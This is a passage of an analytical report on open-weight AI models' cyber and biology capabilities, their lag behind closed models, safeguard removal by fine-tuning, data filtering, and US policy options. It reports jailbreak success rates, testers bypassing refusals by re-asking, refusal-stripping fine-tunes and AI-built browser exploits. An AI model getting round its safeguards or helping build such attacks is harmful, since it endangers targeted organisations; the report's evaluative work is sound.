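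The lag seems to have narrowed since 2025. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, and found it still weaker at hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, as AISI does. But AISI's new range covers only two models and overlaps with the old one, so it is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

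### One model, several lags

The estimates for a single model can differ by a factor of four.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
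| CAISI, hacking | No estimate | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on a public index of general ability.

Developers can choose to report only the tests on which their models do well. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, and some of the tests were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on those answers. In PortBench, one of the non-public tests, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96 percent.

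Easy tests also make the lag look short. GLM-5.2 scored 98 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics contests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95, although Mythos Preview did almost twice as well on PortBench. A test can no longer separate strong models once they all score above 95 percent. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure old and new models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

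Long tasks have the opposite effect, because small weaknesses add up. Suppose that the 32 steps of the network attack were equally hard, and that one failure ended the attempt. A model that completed each step 98 percent of the time would finish

0.98^32 ≈ 52 percent

of its attacks, while a model that managed 93 percent per step would finish only 10 percent. The two would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes lack the ability to generalize. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more careful, and points out that a model may stall because it can't hack the next machine or because it can't keep to a long plan.

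It isn't clear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other work. Epoch AI estimated in May that they had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January, and it later found a longer lag in hacking. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most severe result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks,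 while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models the institutes had tested did so in six or seven out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, though, and setting off alarms did not count against a model.

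A success rate of one in ten is more useful to an attacker than it sounds. With seven independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52 percent.

The first few failed attempts might alert a real company's security team, but an attacker with a long list of companies needs only one attempt at each.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

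Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags depend on what it is judged to have matched. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored about where closed models had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That would have been in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic publication *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack without human help, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. They can both be right, because a model can gain an ability without being as good at it as the first model that had it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for stricter controls, so its description deserves more caution than Epoch AI's.

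### What the models refuse

CAISI measured the lag with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off, because refusals would have lowered their scores. An ordinary attacker with a Claude or ChatGPT account has to deal with those safeguards, and so often has to choose between a stronger model that refuses and a weaker one that helps.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, such as requests for help with sabotage, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI set it 10 tasks that involved building a working attack over as many as 300 turns without stating a criminal purpose, which a real criminal would have no reason to state either. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got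 past this by asking a few more times.

GLM-5.3 seems no better protected, despite the two weeks of extra work. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. These percentages are for the model as released, with its refusals intact.

The evidence on biology is thinner. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. The model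 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. If SaferAI is right, the lag is too short to expect free models to remain harmless in biology for years. AISI warns against inferring anything about other subjects from its hacking results.

### What they cost to run

Open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on narrow tasks that both could complete reliably. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents for tasks that cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

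An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes completes.

The comparison also exaggerates the price advantage of open weights, because the Opus models are large and expensive. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the test. The advertised prices are for a hosted service, so they leave out the hardware an attacker would need to run the model privately.

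### A short lag can hide a large gap

A lag is the age of the closed model that an open one has matched. The closed models may have improved a little since then or a great deal. If they improve by v points a month and open-weight models trail by τ months, the gap in ability is

v × τ.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 with a lag of eight months, so the closed models were improving by about 58 points a month. If they had improved twice as fast and the lag had still been eight months, the gap would have been 920 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success would then have been about 200 times DeepSeek's, instead of 14 times.

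By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on hacking in June 2026, because it had caught up with a model from February. But in April Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on the V8 test, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

The closed models then improved sharply again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. On a test of whole attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. OpenAI had rated its earlier models "High" for hacking, but it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", a level that includes the ability to find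 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

If the lag remains at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra within about seven months of Astra's release. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in capability. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 reproduced an important part of that jump within five months, but this is only one case, and the next jump may be harder to copy.

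In the meantime, the size of the gap matters most to well-defended organizations. Attackers may already be able to use Kimi K3 to break into a small company with old software and no security staff, so their lack of access to GPT-6 Astra does little to protect it. That lack of access does much more to protect a bank with a hardened network.

### What six months gives defenders

The organizations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but users are protected only once they install the fixes.

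Suppose that open-weight models will match a restricted model after T days, that defenders find flaws at a steady rate until then, and that each flaw takes d days to go from discovery to a fix on users' machines. The share of the flaws fixed in time is

1 − d ÷ T.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, so a finished fix waits at most seven days. With a six-month (182-day) lag, that leaves 1 − 7 ÷ 182 ≈ 96 percent of the lag. This is the best case, because it leaves out the time to write the fix and assumes that everyone installs the update at once. The longer delays in the table are invented to show what happens to slower organizations.

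| Days from discovery to installed fix | Fixed in time with a six-month lag | Fixed in time with a four-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 96% | 94% |
| 30 | 84% | 75% |
| 90 | 51% | 26% |

Cutting the lag from six months to four hardly affects a browser maker but halves the benefit for an organization that takes three months to update its machines. A hospital that can update machines only when nobody needs them could easily be that slow. Defenders without access to the restricted model can't start until somebody tells them about a flaw, so narrow trusted-access programs waste part of the lag.

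Fixing a flaw also becomes more dangerous once attackers have a capable model. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix, and work out the flaw from it, before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave this task to GLM-5.3. For each of six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. They described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

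With weekly updates, an attacker who starts when a version comes out and needs two days has

7 − 2 = 5 days

in which to use the result, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. A fix that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published in the spring carried much less of this risk, because few attackers then had the skill or the model to exploit it so quickly. That is a reason to clear a backlog of flaws before an open-weight model catches up.

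Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed, so the danger varies by software. The most recent Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. With daily updates, an attack that took two days to build would come too late, but one that took 12 hours would still work for half a day.

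## Can an open-weight model be controlled after release?

A developer can't recall published weights, and others can remove the protections trained into them, usually for very little money. The developer's best chance to limit misuse therefore comes before release. After that, control depends mostly on the companies that host the model, the sites that distribute it and the hardware it needs.

### What survives publication

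A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

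| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
| --- | --- |
| Usage monitoring | Gone for private copies; a hosting company can still monitor its own customers |
| Account bans | Gone for private copies, which need no account |
| Filters | Users can run the model without them |
| Updates | The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it |
| Withdrawal | Stops downloads from the developer's page, not the use of existing copies |
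| Trained refusals | Remain until somebody removes them |
| Missing knowledge | Remains missing until somebody teaches or supplies it |

Anyone with access to an open-weight model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital can use this to adapt the model to its own records, but others can use it to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals this way before release to see what an attacker would end up with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

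Most users don't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards themselves, because a competent team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a reason to judge a release by what the most capable users could turn it into. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, produced the framework jointly.

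Nobody seems to have a precise count of models modified to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues put the number of text models fine-tuned specifically for this purpose in the thousands. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, the modified models would be roughly 1 to 5 percent of a collection of that size.

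That share is a poor measure of harm. Some people remove refusals so they can write violent fiction or study malicious code, and one popular model can matter more than a thousand that nobody uses. Attackers also may not need a modified model, since GLM-5.2 attempted every hacking task that did not state a criminal purpose. Harm from image models is better documented. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

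### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers usually teach a model to refuse requests after it has learned most of what it knows. This changes how the model responds but leaves much of its knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again.

Tamper-resistance training tries to make the knowledge harder to recover. In one approach, the developer plays the attacker. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let A(θ) be the parameters after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model on dangerous material. The developer looks for the θ that minimizes

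E_ordinary(θ) − λ × E_dangerous(A(θ)).

Each E measures the model's errors on one type of task, and λ is the weight the developer gives to resistance. A good solution is a model that makes few errors on ordinary tasks and still makes many on dangerous ones after the attack. But A covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate, and an attacker can choose a different one.

Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up and is meant to leave its activity on other topics unchanged. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a model to forget a subject.

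None of these methods has held up well. Researchers commonly measure a defense by how many steps of fine-tuning it survives, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after a small batch of examples. Those who design a defense often report that it survives training on thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack the same defenses, the best ones last several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. In a November 2025 *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the limit for unlearning at fewer than 100 examples. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

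Progress is hard to judge because researchers have used different attacks and measures to test models' resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a standard set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of open-weight safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

Developers also say little about whether they use tamper-resistance training. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of it. Some of the developers may have used it without saying so.

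### Deep Ignorance

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on the same collection with material related to biological weapons filtered out.

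A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant topics. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a weaker version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

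The researchers measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers dropped the items that other models could answer without reading the question. They also wrote a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

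The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with defenses added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

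Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. A filtered model given a paper's abstract could answer questions about the paper, so a model with a search tool could make up for some of what it never learned. Circuit breaking prevented the model from using the supplied text this way, and combining it with filtering protected against more attacks than either method did alone. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers also planted false facts about dangerous biology in the training data, but this did not help and sometimes improved the model's scores.

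The failure with supplied text matters less if the user has to find the right paper, because someone who can do that could also read it. But experts search better than novices, and a model that knows the field may search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues say nobody has tested this directly in large models.

### What it costs to undo

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with other defenses, but it isn't much work for a computer. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the Deep Ignorance attacks took about 10 hours on an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. At $5 an hour, that is

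10 × $5 = $50.

Anyone who can run 100 steps can usually run 10,000 by leaving the computer on for longer.

The attacker also needs training data, which may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of documents. Its creators had spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. If that is right, filtering mainly protects against people who don't know the subject and can't get help from someone who does. The protection would shrink considerably if somebody published a suitable dataset or a model already trained on one.

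In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues reported on protein language models, a case where data is no obstacle. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and help biologists design new ones. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training data.

The filter worked better on larger models. The unfiltered models became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models improved only 36 percent as much on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to filter a very large model without making it less useful.

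Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, however. Even for the largest model it cost no more than about $80 in computing. The sequences come from public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to assemble them. Larger models cost more to restore, but if the cost rose in proportion to size, a model 100 times as large would still need only about

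100 × $80 = $8,000.

This rough extrapolation from small, specialized models suggests that a model's size won't stop a determined group if the data is freely available.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), from the same month, also questions why the Deep Ignorance models resisted for so long. Rewriting a model's parameters can make it learn faster or slower during fine-tuning without changing any of its answers. When the paper applied this method to the Deep Ignorance models, the rewritten unfiltered model learned the dangerous subject more slowly than a filtered one. In one comparison, after the attack, the filtered model scored 54 percent on questions it had not trained on, and the rewritten unfiltered model scored 43 percent.

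The filtered models lacked the knowledge when they were released. But slow learning under attack doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because a developer could make a model learn slowly without removing anything. A regulator who accepted "survives 10,000 steps" as a safety standard might therefore be certifying a model whose resistance depends only on how its weights are arranged, which an attacker could change.

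Filtering out whole documents also discards useful text, because a long document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing only the dangerous passages. Its experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models were too small to have dangerous capabilities.

Light filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological content and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. A model may still learn most of a subject from half the texts, particularly if the texts repeat each other.

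### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents, which includes much of the biology relevant to weapons. Filtering works less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on whole scientific fields than on niche topics within them.

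Hacking depends more on skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand the code, which it usually has. If a developer removed every article about famous attacks from the training data, a model that had learned to program and debug would still have most of what it needed. Removing the programming material as well would leave a model that few companies wanted. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

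OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking supports the same conclusion. The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, and rarely because it lacked security knowledge. Fixing these weaknesses would also make a model better at office work, so no filter aimed at hacking would prevent the improvement.

Hacking skills are also easier to restore than biological ones. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a practice target worked, so a model can get plenty of feedback for learning by trial and error. Testing an idea in biology takes a laboratory, trained people and time.

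So filtering is most promising where open-weight models may not yet be good enough to help a novice, and least promising where attackers can already use them. It also deprives legitimate biologists of a free model with knowledge of their field. A developer might solve this by confining dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training, deleting those parameters before publication, and keeping a complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

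### Testing the worst case

A developer can also estimate how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, and publish the weights only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. For that estimate, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

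For biology, the researchers removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to do relevant tasks and use a web browser more effectively. They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

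Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 practice hacking challenges, which hardly improved its hacking ability. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

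According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field even after this training. The company also asked outsiders to comment on the method. One of them, METR (2025), examined how OpenAI did the fine-tuning but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, because it measures what an attacker could get out of the weights. But it only measures what was possible at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's training sets were fairly small and its tools simple. Somebody with better methods in 2027 will be able to apply them to the same weights. A developer that discovers a new risk in a closed model can add a safeguard, but gpt-oss has to remain safe against techniques that nobody had invented when OpenAI tested it.

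Comparing a new model with those already available has a further drawback. OpenAI gave weight to the fact that gpt-oss was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. Suppose that each of ten successive releases scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skill. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together they add

10 × 3 = 30 points.

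Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering a model's absolute level of risk. A developer would then eventually have to stop, even if its competitors were only 3 points behind.

Few developers report testing what happens after someone tampers with their models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten model families and found a published test of this for only one, gpt-oss.

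Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI recommends such tests. It also says that a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, and that a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. Z.ai followed part of this approach with GLM-5.3. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model to other users through its own service, and released the weights last. A staged release gives defenders some time and lets the developer change its mind, but only until the weights are out. The framework also leaves the release decision to the developer's overall judgment, which is a weak check on a company that wants to release the weights.

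### Hosts, download sites and licenses

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can filter requests, keep records and ban accounts, but a customer it turns away can go to a less strict host. Hosts can still make misuse harder for people who have neither the hardware nor the skill to run a large model themselves.

Download platforms such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope can remove a model or require users to identify themselves. Removal doesn't affect existing copies, which people can upload elsewhere, but it probably keeps some casual users from finding a harmful model.

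Platforms also have to work out what they are hosting. Somebody can modify a model, rename it and upload it again without the original terms of use. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights which model another one came from, but checking a whole platform is a large task. To compare 200,000 models with 50 possible ancestors each, a platform would need

200,000 × 50 = 10 million

comparisons. Developers can put a hidden mark in the weights to make copies easier to recognize, but common modifications often erase it. Merging two models or distilling one into another makes the ancestry harder still to establish.

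Licenses are weaker than either of these controls. A license can prohibit military or criminal use, but the developer may never learn of a violation. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license explicitly prohibited. Licenses also won't deter a ransomware gang. They work best on companies with reputations and assets to protect, and can make Airbnb or DoorDash negotiate with a developer.

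### How much hardware a large model needs

The biggest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. Consider a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. The memory needed to hold its weights is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bytes.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but can make the model slightly worse. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips is the model's size in gigabytes divided by 141, rounded up. The last column uses the same $5 an hour as before.

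| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 chips needed | Rent per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 | $200 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | $100 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | $50 |

The model needs more memory than this to process requests, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so even the smallest version would probably take two servers, or 16 chips. Together they would cost $80 an hour, or about $58,000 for a month of continuous use. Fine-tuning the model would take more chips than running it.

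Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from the largest models. Judging by the rental prices, the barrier seems somewhat lower. A criminal group that earns millions from ransomware can afford $80 an hour and can stop paying when it has finished. A lone novice would have more trouble, mostly because setting up a model across 16 chips takes expertise.

Anyone who rents computing power to run a model has to deal with a cloud company, which can ask for identification and cooperate with the police. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a rule would apply whether the customer ran a Chinese model or an American one. But a provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is running, and it would have to inspect private workloads to find out.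 Attackers could also use a foreign provider or chips they own.

Control over hardware matters less for smaller models. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If small models keep improving, a capability that requires 16 chips this year may require only one in a year or two. Hardware controls can therefore delay misuse of the largest models, but they can't make a dangerous release safe.

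### Whom the American proposals would reach

US proposals to restrict Chinese models differ mainly in whom they would affect. They include blacklisting the developers, making hosts liable for harm, banning government purchases and requiring companies to disclose which models they use.

| Proposal | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklisting developers | The developer, its suppliers and its paying customers | Anyone who downloads the weights for free |
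| Liability for hosts | American hosting companies and perhaps download sites | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Procurement ban | Government agencies, and contractors if the ban covers them | Everyone else |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies that build products on Chinese models | Anyone prepared to lie, including criminals |

In January 2025 the Commerce Department blacklisted Z.ai by putting it on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the firms listed. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, and Hugging Face used it to investigate a break-in. The listing may have made chips harder for Z.ai to get, but it did not stop Americans from using the model.

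A stricter blacklist could forbid Americans to do business with the developer at all. That would hurt a company that sells access to its models, but Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. The government's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, pushed customers to switch by cutting off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A downloaded model, by contrast, keeps working without any further contact with its developer.

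A ban on downloads might also require a new law. The emergency-powers act that Redwood Research expects a president to use against departing companies doesn't let the government block imports of "informational materials", and whether that exception covers model weights is unsettled. Courts relied partly on the exception when they halted the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020.

Making hosts liable would affect misuse more directly, because hosts can monitor their customers. If a host had to pay only when it failed to take reasonable precautions, it would have a reason to add filters and investigate suspicious accounts. But if it had to pay for any harm that a Chinese model caused, it would probably stop offering Chinese models. Some of its customers would then run private copies or use a foreign host, and the police would have fewer records. This could push s, the relative severity of displaced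 misuse in the leakage formula, above 1.

A rule on hosts would also make more sense if it covered American open-weight models. Someone can remove the refusals from gpt-oss and misuse it just as they could a Chinese model, and a liability rule that covered only foreign models would give hosts no reason to watch for that.

A procurement ban addresses different worries, such as spying, hidden flaws and dependence on a rival country, which are reasonable concerns for a ministry or an army. Several states barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. That June, members of both parties in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI from China and three other countries, with some exceptions. But a ban on government use does nothing to stop criminals from using these models, and it could hurt an agency in Hugging Face's position after the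 break-in. It would do less harm if the agency already had trusted access to an American model, or a capable American open-weight model on its own servers.

Disclosure is probably the cheapest of the four options. It would let customers like Cursor's, who didn't know they were using a Chinese model, decide for themselves, and it would give Congress better figures than it could get from three companies. Enforcement would depend on identifying which model a modified version came from, which download platforms already find difficult.

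Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill in January 2025 that would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. The ban could have applied to individuals who download a model, but the government would have had to monitor downloads to enforce it. Security teams, researchers and businesses would have been the most likely to comply, while criminals willing to extort money from a hospital would have had little reason to.

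## Do attackers move to models that nobody monitors?

Criminals and spies already use open-weight models, but it is hard to tell how many switched because an American safeguard stopped them. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It said AI was making attacks cheaper, largely because of easily available free attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

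These resellers sell access to a developer's hosted model without permission. Their customers still use a monitored model and have to get past its filters. But the developer sees only the reseller's account, so a ban may just send the attacker to another reseller.

On December 5 the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). It described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

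Both the NCSC and the FBI singled out ARTEX, a free Chinese program released in July 2026. It is meant for penetration testing, in which an organization has its own systems attacked to find flaws. The operator connects ARTEX to any language model, and its AI agents then carry out the attack, from finding weak points to copying data. An attacker who ran ARTEX with Claude would therefore add as much to the rise the NCSC reported as one who ran it with DeepSeek.

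The timing doesn't separate the two causes either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September, attacks had not yet risen along with the record number of software patches. ARTEX and GLM-5.3, a much stronger open-weight model, had both come out that summer, so either could have driven the rise that followed.

ARTEX's removal from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 did little to stop it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The 8,427 total is also a count of internet addresses, so an operator who changed addresses could appear twice.

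### Which models they used

Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. Two reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people. The American security company CrowdStrike traced a group of these attacks to servers the attacker had left open. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model. For other work, the attacker used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

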